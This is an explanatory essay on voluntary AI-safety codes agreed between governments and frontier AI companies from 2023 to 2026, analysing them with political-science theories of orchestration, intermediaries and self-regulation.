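# Voluntary codes for AI companies: do governments steer or endorse?

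## What are the voluntary codes for AI companies, and what is orchestration?

Voluntary codes for AI companies are written promises about conduct that companies accept at the invitation of a government or an intergovernmental body. No law enforces them. The White House obtained the first major set in July 2023, when seven American developers promised, among other things, to test their models before release and protect them from theft. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, issued a code of conduct the same year. The United Kingdom and South Korea followed in 2024, and the White House reached a new accord in September 2026. All these codes concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

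When a government announces that companies have made promises, officials may have persuaded the companies to do something they would not otherwise have done, or they may have endorsed what the companies already planned. The announcements rarely make clear which happened. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) says both that President Biden's administration "secured" the promises and that the companies "have chosen to undertake" them. The Associated Press story that PBS ran as *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) used the word "brokered", which suggests a middleman. In May 2023, the president and vice president had convened the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to underscore their responsibility, and the White House then hosted a second meeting, on cybersecurity, at the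 companies' request. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the July announcement as a text "enacted by a private-sector company", although the White House issued it.

*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) argues that states still make the decisive choices in non-binding international agreements, setting the agenda, negotiating the text and carrying it out, even when companies take part. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) warns that a public promise can make a company seem to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. Both can be right, because Natorski is writing about how states deal with one another in bodies such as the United Nations and the G7. A government may well control the text of a declaration without controlling what happens inside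 a company.

### Four ways to govern

In political science, a governor is an actor that tries to change the conduct of another actor, the target. Sometimes the governor works through a third party, the intermediary. Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl built a theory on these roles in the book *International Organizations as Orchestrators*. They mainly had in mind intergovernmental organisations, which have ambitious tasks and modest powers, but the framework also applies to governments acting domestically.

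The opening chapter, *Orchestration* (2015), bases the theory on two distinctions. Governing is direct when the governor deals with the target and indirect when it works through a third party. It is hard when the governor can give orders and punish or dismiss whoever disobeys, and soft when the governor can only persuade, help or encourage. When governing is indirect, "hard" and "soft" describe the governor's hold over the third party, not the third party's hold over the target. Combining the two distinctions gives four modes of governing.

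| | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard** | Hierarchy: the governor orders the target to act | Delegation: the governor authorises an agent that it can control |
| **Soft** | Collaboration: the governor persuades the target to regulate itself | Orchestration: the governor enlists a willing intermediary that it cannot control |

A speed limit is an example of hierarchy because the state sets it and fines drivers who exceed it. A health ministry uses collaboration when it persuades bakers to put less salt in their bread without a rule requiring it.

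*Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) uses town water supply as an example of delegation. From the 1980s, many municipalities hired private firms to run their water supply under contracts that fixed the price, water quality and pipe maintenance. Many of the firms skimped on maintenance, and in the 1990s and 2000s many towns took the service back. Delegation is "hard" governance because the governor can take the job away. The third party is an agent, which works because the governor pays and monitors it.

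An intermediary, by contrast, helps because it already wants roughly what the governor wants. Some members of the World Health Organization insisted on being the only source of news about outbreaks on their own soil, and the organisation could not simply overrule them. Once the internet had spread, it mobilised new networks that circulated outbreak information. Here the organisation was the governor, the networks were the intermediaries, and the states that preferred to keep quiet were, in effect, the targets. In orchestration the governor is called the orchestrator. *Orchestrating global governance* (2015), a later chapter by the four authors, describes a chain from an orchestrator, which enlists voluntary help, through the intermediary that gives it, to the target.

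An orchestrator offers support, which can be material, such as money, or ideational, which covers guidance, formal approval and political endorsement. If Abbott and colleagues are right that endorsement can be a means of influence, a government that endorses somebody else's project may be lending its prestige in exchange for some say over the project's direction. It may also get nothing in return, so the endorsement alone doesn't show whether the government influenced the project.

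Hard and soft are also matters of degree. A defence ministry can legally cancel a contract for a late and overpriced weapon, but it rarely does because it fears the financial loss and the embarrassment of changing suppliers, especially to a foreign one. This is formally delegation, but the ministry has to coax its contractor much as an orchestrator would. The legal form of an arrangement, binding or not, is therefore a poor guide to how much control a government has over it.

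### The codes from 2023 to 2026

Eight companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, joined the original seven in making the White House commitments in September 2023 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth company to join in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024).

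The G7 code was developed under Japan's presidency of the group and is named after the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's talks on AI. It consists of eleven actions for organisations that develop and deploy advanced AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7*. The G7 then asked the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, to find ways to monitor who adopted the code. After a pilot in mid-2024, this work led to a reporting framework, which the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* presents as a standard way for organisations to show how their conduct compares with the eleven actions. Leading AI companies agreed to report, as Shamir and Khullar (2025) note in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*.

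At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced a more specific set of promises, set out in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a policy on which model capabilities are dangerous and what the company will do when a model reaches them. By February 2025 the UK government had added more organisations to the original sixteen signatories.

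The most recent code is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) reported that President Trump and six technology chiefs had signed it and that it was voluntary. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, September 2026) named the companies.

| Code | Who invited | Who accepted | What they promised | Who checks |
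|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | White House | Seven companies at first, sixteen by July 2024 | To test models before release, secure them and report their limits | Nobody: Wang and colleagues found no monitoring mechanism |
| Hiroshima code of conduct, 2023 | G7 | Organisations that choose to apply it | To follow eleven actions for responsible AI | Left open at first; the G7 later turned to the OECD |
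| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | United Kingdom and South Korea | Sixteen organisations at first, more by February 2025 | To publish a safety framework and hold back models whose severe risks they cannot contain | The companies, through what they publish |
| Hiroshima reporting framework, 2025 | G7, through the OECD | Companies that volunteer to report | To describe in a standard form how they apply the code | The companies report on themselves |
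| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | White House | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | To have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | The external auditor, and an overseer whom Trump said he would name |

The codes in these rows overlap in both signatories and content. Nine of the sixteen organisations on the first Seoul list (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had already accepted the White House commitments. The Seoul text also includes all eight White House promises, from outside testing to research on society's greatest challenges, as "current best practices". It adds a risk threshold. Companies undertake to say in advance what level of severe risk they would find intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep the risk below it.

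Codes define "frontier" differently, and the definition determines which models the commitments cover. In July 2023, the White House commitments covered only generative models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company whose best model was weaker than GPT-4 could therefore have signed without having to do anything until it surpassed the leading models. In September, when companies with less advanced models joined, the White House changed the benchmark to each company's own most advanced model. In Seoul, the UK and South Korean governments defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Under that definition, a company can move in and out of the code's scope as its competitors release new models.

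All five codes belong in the soft row of the four-mode table because no government can compel a company to keep its promises. Their column is harder to determine. In each code, companies make promises about their own conduct, which at first sight looks like collaboration.

Without a penalty, a company can decline to sign, sign and do nothing, keep only part of its promise, or keep it in a form that no outsider can verify. Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures seldom reorganise markets and supply chains, so a promise that depends on coordinated action may fail even if the company tries to keep it. For instance, a common method of labelling AI-made images is of little use if half of the industry ignores it.

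### Why promises came before law

Officials most openly cited speed as a reason for using voluntary codes. In September 2023 the White House called the commitments "an important bridge to government action" and said that it was drafting an executive order and would pursue legislation with both parties. Governors also commonly turn to outsiders for expertise they lack, and the Seoul text lets companies revise their approach, with public reasons, because the science is still changing; a statute is much slower to amend. Legislatures were an obstacle too. Abbott and colleagues observe that softer arrangements often escape the attention that formal grants of authority attract from those who can veto them, and Biden could announce promises without a vote in Congress. Voluntary codes could also include foreign companies. The Seoul signatories included firms from France, China and the United Arab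 Emirates, which a British or Korean law could not easily have reached, and the Biden administration consulted twenty other governments on its commitments without having to negotiate a treaty. The fear of driving a valuable industry abroad is harder to document. The White House did not give this reason in 2023, though in July 2024 it listed a deeper American lead in AI among its policy aims.

Legislation remained an option in some places. The European Union imposed binding duties through its AI Act, and the companies that signed in Washington said they intended to keep their promises until regulation on the same issues came into force. British officials were less definite about what would come next. On the day of the Seoul announcement, a reporter asked the responsible ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments. The ministry replied that the agreements "speak for themselves", according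 to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. In the United States, President Biden signed an executive order in autumn 2023 that built on the voluntary commitments. President Trump later rescinded the order, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

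## How does orchestration work, and when do governments choose it?

The theory of orchestration grew out of research on multinational companies and the rules they follow abroad. Treaties and intergovernmental organisations had done little to control how these companies treated foreign workers and the environment, so campaigners, companies and industry groups began writing voluntary standards. *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2010; first published in 2009) examines what governments could add to these private schemes.

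Most companies had too little reason to join a voluntary scheme. A company weighs the cost of meeting a standard against what it gains from customers, investors and staff who care about the standard. But consumers know little about factories on another continent, confuse one label with another and often refuse to pay more. A strict scheme therefore attracts few companies, while a lenient one loses the public trust that made its label valuable. In forestry, timber companies created their own labels to compete with the Forest Stewardship Council, an independent certification body. The industry labels then became stricter in some respects, and the Council relaxed some of its requirements.

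Abbott and Snidal thought that governments and intergovernmental organisations could help the better standards win such contests but rarely tried. They called this gap the "orchestration deficit". The World Bank, for instance, encouraged developing countries to use independent forest certification but refused to endorse any particular scheme. Abbott and Snidal considered this a missed opportunity to strengthen the good schemes.

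### Directive and facilitative orchestration

Directive orchestration relies on powers only a public authority has, or on benefits it can withhold. A government can relax some legal requirements for companies that join an approved scheme, buy only from suppliers that meet its standards, or set minimum procedures for the schemes. Purchasing can provide a lot of leverage. When Abbott and Snidal were writing, UN agencies alone bought more than $10 billion of goods and services a year.

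A government can also require companies to disclose how they operate abroad, and it can punish false statements, even where the underlying conduct is legal. In 2002 the California Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit against Nike over its public statements about working conditions in the foreign factories that made its goods. Nike settled the next year and agreed to donate $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, which monitors factories.

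Facilitative orchestration relies on help and encouragement. The British development ministry supported the Ethical Trading Initiative from its creation, and the city of Bonn provided offices for the Forest Stewardship Council. States can also channel support through an intergovernmental organisation. Abbott and Snidal say this can "launder" the support, removing the suspicion that the scheme serves one country's interests. They considered facilitation the more important form internationally because few intergovernmental organisations can give companies orders or offer them large enough rewards.

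Directive orchestration fits less well in the later four-mode theory, where "orchestration" applies only when the governor does not control the intermediary. A government that imposes mandatory procedures on a certification scheme does control it, so the relationship looks more like hierarchy or delegation.

### What an orchestrator offers

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) turned to orchestration after persuasion had brought limited results. For several years it had urged companies to report on their social and environmental effects and had worked on a common format for the reports. It then joined two American non-profit organisations, CERES and the Tellus Institute, in bringing interested parties together to form the Global Reporting Initiative (Abbott and Hale, 2014, *Orchestrating Global Solution Networks*). UNEP and the two non-profits were the orchestrators, the Initiative was the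 intermediary, and the companies that were to report were the targets. By 2014 more than 1,800 companies used the Initiative's standard.

Convening, or bringing potential partners together, gives them a safe reason to meet. Companies and campaigning groups often distrust one another, and talks take time and money that may be wasted. An invitation from a body that both sides consider neutral reduces the time and money needed and reassures the weaker side that the stronger one won't take over. The British development ministry convened oil companies, campaigning groups and governments to tackle corruption in oil and mining. They formed the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, and more than forty countries were applying its disclosure standards by 2014. The ministry invited only certain organisations to the founding talks, so it had influenced the result before they began.

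An orchestrator can also set the agenda by defining the problem and often proposing a first design. The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm, convened major banks and guided them towards the Equator Principles, which apply social and environmental safeguards to private lending for large projects. The Corporation got private lenders to follow rules close to its own, without the banks having to invent a workable standard themselves.

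Assistance helps an intermediary do more. It is seldom money, partly because many orchestrators have little and partly because paying for a service turns the relationship into a contract. UNEP gave the Global Reporting Initiative administrative help in its early years and helped persuade the Dutch government to host its secretariat. Technical advice is more common. World Bank specialists showed oil companies how to sell the natural gas they had been burning off at their wells, and the companies committed to phasing out the burning. The companies had a commercial motive to listen, and the Bank kept some leverage by helping only with projects that used the gas.

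Endorsement gives a new organisation recognition that it would take years to earn alone. The United Nations hosted the Global Reporting Initiative's launch at the General Assembly, and a UN summit in 2002 gave it further backing. According to Abbott and Hale, this support was broad enough to make the Initiative's format the de facto global standard. Endorsement can also make rival schemes compete to improve, especially if the orchestrator publishes its criteria and rejects schemes that fall short, because schemes have no reason to change if every applicant is endorsed.

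Coordination is useful where many organisations already work on the same problem. Roll Back Malaria, a partnership that the World Health Organization orchestrated, has more than 500 partners. Each learns what the others are doing and can avoid duplicating their work. In product certification, competing labels confuse buyers and burden producers. An orchestrator could support the best-run schemes and encourage the rest to match them.

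Orchestration is less common than these examples suggest. Abbott and Hale checked 223 international networks and found it in 53. At least one of six organisations (the American and British governments, UNEP, the World Bank, the World Health Organization and the conservation group WWF) was involved in 42 of the 53. Orchestrators most often helped to start a network, less often supported it and least often shaped its goals or structure. On this evidence, they start networks more often than they steer them, although they can also steer a network by choosing its founding members.

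Orchestration can fail even when a government has ample resources and experience. Britain had already orchestrated successful climate networks when, in 2009, its energy and climate department became concerned about carbon offsets, which let buyers compensate for their emissions by paying for reductions elsewhere. The department created a body to award a seal of quality to reliable offsets. The body's standards excluded some of the leading private schemes and ignored side benefits, such as sustainable development, that many providers valued. People in the market doubted the body's expertise and already looked to industry associations for guidance, so the seal had little value to providers. The body closed in 2011.

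### Shared goals in place of a contract

Political scientists usually explain indirect governance with principal-agent theory, in which a governor, called the principal, delegates a task to an agent. The main danger is that the agent neglects the task, as the private water firms did. Because the principal can monitor and punish the agent, it can choose the most capable one and worry less about whether the agent believes in the task.

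An orchestrator can't do this, so it has to choose a third party that already wants the result. Abbott and colleagues conclude that an orchestrator needs information earlier than a principal does, because it has to judge the intermediary's motives before the work starts rather than check performance afterwards. Intermediaries are often willing to do the work but lack the ability, whereas the typical problem with a capable agent is unwillingness.

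Foreign donors faced this problem in Kosovo after the war. They wanted to reconcile the ethnic communities, and the local groups most willing to help were multi-ethnic and multilingual, run by women, young intellectuals and others free of ethnic hatred. Because these groups refused to take sides, people on every side despised them, and they achieved little. The donors could have made them more popular only by encouraging them to take sides, which would have undermined reconciliation.

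Goals that match at the start can also diverge, and support can speed this up. After the European Union created its single market in 1992, governments helped their domestic banks merge and expand abroad so that foreign rivals couldn't buy them. As the banks became more international, they depended less on their home markets. In the early 2010s many of the largest lobbied for European supervision of banking, against the wishes of the governments that had helped them grow. An orchestrator can then withdraw its support, but the intermediary may no longer need it.

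An intermediary that loses interest may leave openly or stay and make only symbolic efforts. Symbolic efforts are harder to detect because the meetings and announcements continue. Abbott and colleagues call a related failure "whitewashing", in which a governor works with intermediaries that can't contribute anything useful and only appears to govern.

Weak control has advantages when a third party's usefulness depends on its independence. States admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency only if they don't regard the agency as another government's tool. A central bank's promise of low inflation is credible only if ministers can't easily overrule the bank. Many arrangements combine strong and weak control. For example, a government appoints central bankers by law but then has to rely on persuasion to influence them.

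### When governors choose orchestration

The 2015 book set out six hypotheses about when orchestration occurs. Two concern member states, which give an intergovernmental organisation its mandate and monitor how its staff use it.

| Condition | Why it should make orchestration more likely |
|---|---|
| Weak capacities | A governor short of money, staff or legal authority has to draw on what others have |
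| Available intermediaries | Soft methods work only if some third party is both willing and able to help |
| A focal position | Others look to a focal organisation for leadership on an issue, so they are more likely to accept its invitation |
| Entrepreneurial staff | Officials have to seek partners outside their organisation and try unfamiliar methods |
| Divided member states | States that disagree are unlikely to grant strong powers or approve a treaty |
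| Weak oversight | Staff can start working with outsiders before a member state objects |

Abbott and colleagues add that national governments also weigh political considerations. Democratic governments must deliver results to the public and are more willing than autocratic ones to give up control to get them. Governments tend to choose hard control for goals they consider highly important, while orchestration takes fewer resources and suits lower-priority goals. Governments that want credit have reason to delegate, since the success of an agent they closely control reflects on them, while those that want to avoid blame have reason to orchestrate. Russia, for instance, could use the separatists in eastern Ukraine only as long as people did not believe Moscow controlled them.

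### What the 2015 case studies found

The Principles for Responsible Investment, another UNEP project, is a network of investors that urges financial institutions to consider social and environmental matters when they invest. UNEP's Finance Initiative, which works with the financial industry, set it up with the UN Global Compact, the United Nations' voluntary programme for companies. UNEP had little access to large investors or influence over them. The investors in the network provided both in return for UNEP's support and endorsement.

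Cornis van der Lugt and Klaus Dingwerth, in *Governing where focality is low* (2015), compared this history with the hypotheses. UNEP had limited capabilities of its own, as the theory predicts. Its member states disagreed about whether to regulate companies' environmental performance through binding agreements. They monitored the Geneva office and the Paris industry division only moderately, and both had entrepreneurial cultures, so staff had room to experiment.

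The hypothesis about a focal position failed, because UNEP orchestrated in areas where it was not the organisation that others looked to first. The field of sustainability had become crowded, and UNEP moved into new policy areas to show that it was still relevant. Van der Lugt and Dingwerth conclude that an organisation can use orchestration to make up for a weak position. Abbott and Hale, however, describe UNEP as "legitimate, focal and expert" in their account of the same project. Both descriptions may be accurate, since UNEP was prominent in environmental policy and a newcomer to finance. But the hypothesis is difficult to test if an organisation's focal status depends on where an analyst draws the boundary of its field.

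The successful predictions also deserve some caution, because UNEP had been a prominent example in the early writing on orchestration. As van der Lugt and Dingwerth acknowledge, a good fit was therefore unsurprising. A stronger test would use organisations that did not inform the theory.

The European Commission is a harder case for the theory because it is one of the most powerful regulators in international politics, so its need for helpers is less obvious. Michael Blauberger and Berthold Rittberger, in *Orchestrating policy implementation* (2015), studied how it works through networks of national regulators in competition and telecommunications policy. In both fields the Commission lacked the operational means to carry out EU policy itself, so a governor can have extensive legal powers and still be too weak to act alone. Disagreement over goals affected how closely the Commission worked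 with each network. In telecommunications, member states that disagreed with the Commission resisted closer ties between the two. In competition policy, goals had converged, and the Commission was willing to hand enforcement to national authorities and work closely with their network.

Tine Hanrieder's chapter on the World Health Organization, *WHO orchestrates?*, finds that a focal position is critical for recruiting new partners in global health, a field that has become much more crowded since the 1980s. The WHO turned newcomers into allies in disease surveillance and even gained some independence from its member states. Together with the UNEP case, this suggests that a focal position makes partners easier to recruit but isn't essential.

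An organisation's existing partners can block it from working with new ones. The International Labour Organization gives trade unions and employers a formal role alongside governments. Baccaro (2015), in *Orchestration for the “social partners” only*, calls its approach "corporatist" orchestration, built around these two groups. Abbott and Hale report that unions and employers have resisted the organisation's work with other campaigning and private groups. The organisation therefore can't easily enlist other capable intermediaries, even when they are available.

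*International Organizations as Orchestrators* reports that its cases "broadly confirm" its hypotheses. The one surprise was that states often welcome orchestration because it achieves some governance without creating strong institutions. This complicates the hypothesis about weak oversight, which assumes that states would stop orchestration if they were paying attention. It also suggests that orchestration is popular partly because it lets states avoid strong rules.

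### Criticisms of the theory

One objection is that the concept covers too much. Abbott and Snidal's early version ranged from mandatory disclosure to hosting an office. Abbott and Hale count the mayor of London as an orchestrator for convening the mayors of other large cities, although they were his peers and his city joined the network. The later definition is narrower, but delegation and orchestration still overlap, as with the defence ministry that has to coax its contractor. Intermediaries and targets can also be hard to tell apart. In the Commission's networks, the national regulators belong to the networks that are meant to influence them. The concept is useful as long as anyone applying it can name the intermediary and explain why the governor can't command or replace it.

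Soft influence is also hard to observe. If a ministry praises an industry scheme and the scheme then tightens its standards, the ministry may have caused the change, or it may have picked a scheme that was about to tighten them anyway. Better evidence would be a condition that the ministry attached to its support, or a demand that the intermediary first resisted and then accepted. The Global Reporting Initiative allows a rough before-and-after comparison, because UNEP had already tried persuading companies directly, but interest in corporate reporting might have grown over those years anyway.

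Abbott and colleagues reply that where delegation is impossible, orchestration should be compared with no governance at all, and even fairly ineffective orchestration may be better than that. This is a reasonable standard for deciding whether to try orchestration, but it doesn't show that the orchestrator caused any improvement. About three-quarters of the networks that Abbott and Hale checked showed no sign of orchestration, so private actors often organise themselves.

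The most serious criticism is that orchestration succeeds only where the intermediary already wanted what the governor wanted. Part of the answer is that people who share a goal may still fail to act on it, because they lack information or recognition or because each is waiting for the others to move first. An orchestrator can remove those obstacles. The governor and intermediary also don't need identical goals, as long as their goals overlap enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

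Orchestration tends to fail when an intermediary has to risk large losses on the governor's behalf. Abbott and colleagues illustrate this limit of their theory with two historical examples. The city-states of Renaissance Italy relied on mercenary captains, the *condottieri*, but couldn't make them fight battles that threatened their livelihoods and their lives. Early modern states that used unpaid local notables to collect taxes had trouble taxing the notables themselves. Both kinds of state solved the problem by turning to paid officials under strict control.

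Orchestration also poses a problem for democratic accountability. Voters can hold a government responsible for an agent it controls, but an orchestrator can't fully answer for intermediaries outside its control. Abbott and colleagues respond that long chains of delegation often leave voters with only fictitious control too, and that partners who depend on one another have to give reasons and listen. The first point shows only that delegation has the same problem. The second is more persuasive where the partners include the people the rules affect.

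### Expectations for the AI codes

The theory predicts that governments will turn to voluntary AI codes when officials lack technical expertise and legislators are divided. The G7 and the OECD should depend more on soft methods than the White House does, since it can also use government purchasing and, with Congress, legislation. Orchestration in the strict sense requires an intermediary that wants safer AI and that the companies don't dominate; without one, a government is left with direct persuasion. Endorsement should influence companies most when they value it and the government can refuse it. Companies should keep easy promises, such as publishing a policy, more readily than promises that could lose them a lot of money, such as holding back a profitable model. If Abbott and colleagues are right that governors prefer hard control for the matters they consider most important, a government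 that relies on voluntary codes for years probably either can't pass a law or doesn't regard the risk as urgent.

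## Who is the intermediary when companies promise to regulate themselves?

In orchestration, a government works through an intermediary to change the conduct of a third party, the target. When OpenAI promised the White House that it would test its models before release, it was both intermediary and target. The same is true of any developer that makes a promise about its own models, so on a strict reading the codes are what *Orchestration* calls collaboration.

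An intermediary is useful because it keeps pressing the target to act when the target would rather not. A developer may sincerely want its models to be safe, but it also wants to sell them. When these goals conflict, nobody else in the arrangement has both a reason to insist on safety and a role in securing it.

When a company promises to regulate itself, its safety team could be a kind of intermediary inside the company. A public promise may help the team argue against colleagues who want to release a model sooner. But the team's members are employees, and the executives they would have to restrain can overrule or dismiss them.

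### The regulator-intermediary-target model

Two of the theory's founders, Abbott and Snidal, later widened it with the political scientist David Levi-Faur. In the usual picture of regulation, a regulator makes rules for a target. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) places an intermediary between the two, defined as anyone who acts with the regulator, directly or indirectly, to affect the target's behaviour. There can be several intermediaries in a row. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration enlists independent bodies to accredit private auditors, who then monitor food imports.

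The model covers both delegation and orchestration because it does not specify how much control the regulator has over the intermediary. It also allows one actor to have two roles. In Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, an industry association is the regulator and its own members are the targets. An association can also be an intermediary between a government and its members. Abbott and colleagues accept that such an association might belong to the targets, but think its interests may differ somewhat from those of any one member because it acts for the whole industry.

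Regulators turn to intermediaries for practical capacity, expertise, independence and legitimacy. A frontier developer knows its models better than any official does and can change them without asking anyone. But it is also the target of the regulation, so it lacks the independence that Abbott and colleagues consider essential for credible monitoring.

If the same actor can be both intermediary and target, an analyst can find an intermediary almost anywhere, even where a company has merely promised to behave well. The 2017 model is useful for identifying who takes part in a code, but the four modes are better for judging how much control the governor has. For the AI codes, the practical test is whether anyone between the government and the company could want a promise kept when the company does not, and could act to get it kept.

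### Developers as governors of their customers

One way to identify three parties is to treat the developer as an intermediary between the government and the people and companies that use its models. Developers sell access to the public and to deployers, which are companies that build products on the models. No government could deal with each of these users. Abbott and colleagues' 2015 article lists access to targets among the reasons for governing indirectly. Its example is the Global Environment Facility, an international fund that relies on agencies already working in developing countries to manage its climate adaptation programmes. An AI developer has similar access because it writes the terms of use, can train a model to refuse certain requests and can close the account of a customer who uses the model for fraud.

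Some of the White House promises make the developer an intermediary. The companies undertook to develop ways of marking AI-generated content and to publish what their models should and should not be used for, and these measures are of little use unless they affect what deployers and users do. The promises to test models and protect them from theft concern the developer's own conduct, as does the Seoul promise to hold back a model whose severe risks the company can't contain. A single document can therefore contain both modes of governing, and the promises about the gravest risks mostly involve no third party.

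Canada dealt with deployers more directly. Its 2023 voluntary code, which Wang and colleagues survey alongside the White House commitments, sets out promises for organisations that manage generative AI systems and for those that develop them. Deployers who sign are themselves targets of the code, so the government doesn't have to rely on developers to supervise them.

Developers also have weaknesses as intermediaries. They would have to discipline customers who pay them. A developer that lets anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can no longer cut off a user who misuses the model. Meta, which signed in both Washington and Seoul, has released many of its models this way.

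*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) considers cloud providers, which supply developers with computing power, as possible intermediaries. A cloud provider is a separate party when it rents machines to a developer that has no data centres of its own. But Google and Microsoft sell computing power and also develop frontier models, and Amazon has invested in Anthropic, so much of the cloud industry shares the developers' interests. Neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul text gives cloud providers the job of supervising developers.

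### The OECD between the G7 and the companies

The G7 has no permanent secretariat and depends on others for ongoing work. Slides by Wyckoff (2023) for a July conference in Vienna describe how the group's leaders told their digital and technology working group to discuss generative AI "in co-operation with the OECD". The OECD was already helping the G7 outline a common vision, due by the end of the year, so it was involved before there was a code to monitor.

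The OECD has an advantage over a developer as an intermediary because it doesn't sell AI. It also had experience with the subject, having adopted its own AI principles in 2019. All seven G7 governments are members, but they share the organization with about thirty others and can't simply give it orders or replace its staff. The relationship is better described as orchestration than delegation, although it has a slight element of delegation because the G7 asked the OECD to do a specific job.

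This applies only to the reporting framework. The code began as collaboration, because the G7 addressed companies directly. When the OECD took on its role, the code's content stayed the same, but a third party now stood between the governments and the companies.

The OECD exerts a modest influence by collecting and publishing reports that companies write about themselves. Journalists and campaigners may add to that influence by acting as what the 2017 model calls tacit intermediaries, whom a regulator never formally engages. For example, a regulator may require companies to disclose information because it expects activists to read it and pressure the companies. The OECD reports could work the same way if they contain enough detail for outsiders to find fault with.

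### Industry bodies in the United States and China

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, five days after the White House published their commitments. The Forum is a non-profit industry body funded by its member companies. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In October 2023 the founders and several philanthropic donors put up more than $10 million for an AI Safety Fund, which supports outside research. The Forum has also published reports on how to write safety frameworks and assess dangerous capabilities. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

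The White House had a part in this, though it is hard to say how large. In the July commitments the companies promised to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared safety standards. A government that asks for a new body and then works through it is orchestrating, as UNEP did with the Global Reporting Initiative. But four competitors are unlikely to have designed a joint organisation in five days. They had probably been planning it while they discussed the commitments with officials, so the clause may reflect their plan as much as the government's wishes. The White House did not choose the Forum's members or fund its work, and the commitments set no conditions for the Forum to keep official support.

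*Beyond Training* (2026), which sorts ways of governing AI models once they are in use, places the Forum under industry self-regulation. The participants set the standards, and enforcement depends on reputation, contracts and pressure from other companies. Such arrangements create "a floor that binds only the signatories", but they can still achieve something where companies are willing. For example, a company can choose to show its models' reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes out before it answers. Much of the research on monitoring these traces has come from voluntary work across companies. *Beyond Training* concludes, however, that voluntary governance can't carry out verification on its own.

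The Forum's record fits this assessment. Its reports and information-sharing help companies do what they are already inclined to do. It has some reason to press a careless member, since a disaster at one company would damage all of them. But the members it would have to criticise also fund it and can leave, so it would be a weak intermediary for any promise a large member wanted to escape.

A Chinese counterpart has closer ties to the state. In December 2024 seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu AI, signed safety commitments under the AI Industry Alliance of China. Among other things, they promised to set up safety teams, test their models and protect data. Several government bodies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, guided the alliance's creation in 2017. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology,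 a research institute under the ministry, runs the alliance's secretariat.

Abbott and his co-authors anticipated this sort of arrangement in 2015, arguing that when a leading industry association owes part of its authority to the government, officials can control it more firmly than its formally private status would suggest. The Chinese ministry can instruct the institute that runs the alliance, whereas the White House had no such power over the Frontier Model Forum. The alliance therefore lies somewhere between an intermediary and an agent.

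Despite the ministry's hold over the secretariat, it is unclear who wanted the commitments. The secretariat may have carried out a ministry plan or gathered promises that the companies were happy to make. Chinese developers had also been subject to binding rules on generative AI services since August 2023, which makes it harder to credit any later change in their conduct to the alliance.

### Evaluators and auditors

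Outside evaluators look like the most promising third party because checking on companies is their job, but much depends on who hires them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) distinguishes three types of auditor. An internal auditor belongs to the organisation being audited. An external auditor is independent but works for it under a contract, which usually fixes the scope of the audit. A third-party auditor has no such contract and may be a regulator, a journalist or a non-profit group.

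When a company picks its own testers and decides what they may examine, the testers are external auditors whom the government has not enlisted and the company can replace. Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017) stress in *Enriching the RIT Framework* that much depends on who selects an intermediary. If several auditors compete for the work, a company can look for a lenient one. In 2012 a fire devastated a factory in Karachi that accredited private auditors had recently certified. Credit rating agencies earned large profits before the financial crisis by assessing products whose risks they badly misjudged.

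A regulator can reduce the danger by accrediting auditors or requiring companies to change auditors regularly, and some auditors will protect their reputations unprompted. In the United States and Britain, public bodies oversee the firms that audit company accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for assessing the leading AI companies, calls for auditors to have deep and timely access to information, and an appendix covers the risks of "auditee pays" models and the alternatives. The 2026 accord promises an external auditor, which raises the same question of who will choose and pay it.

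*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a more formal arrangement, in which private bodies authorised and overseen by the government would certify developers that chose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from tort liability (lawsuits for damages) when customers misuse their models. The certifiers would be a real third party, and since their authority would come from the government, the relationship would be delegation. The reward resembles the legal relief in Abbott and Snidal's directive orchestration, and it is worth more to a company than an appearance at the White House. Competing certifiers might still attract developers with easy tests, so much would depend on how firmly the government oversaw them.

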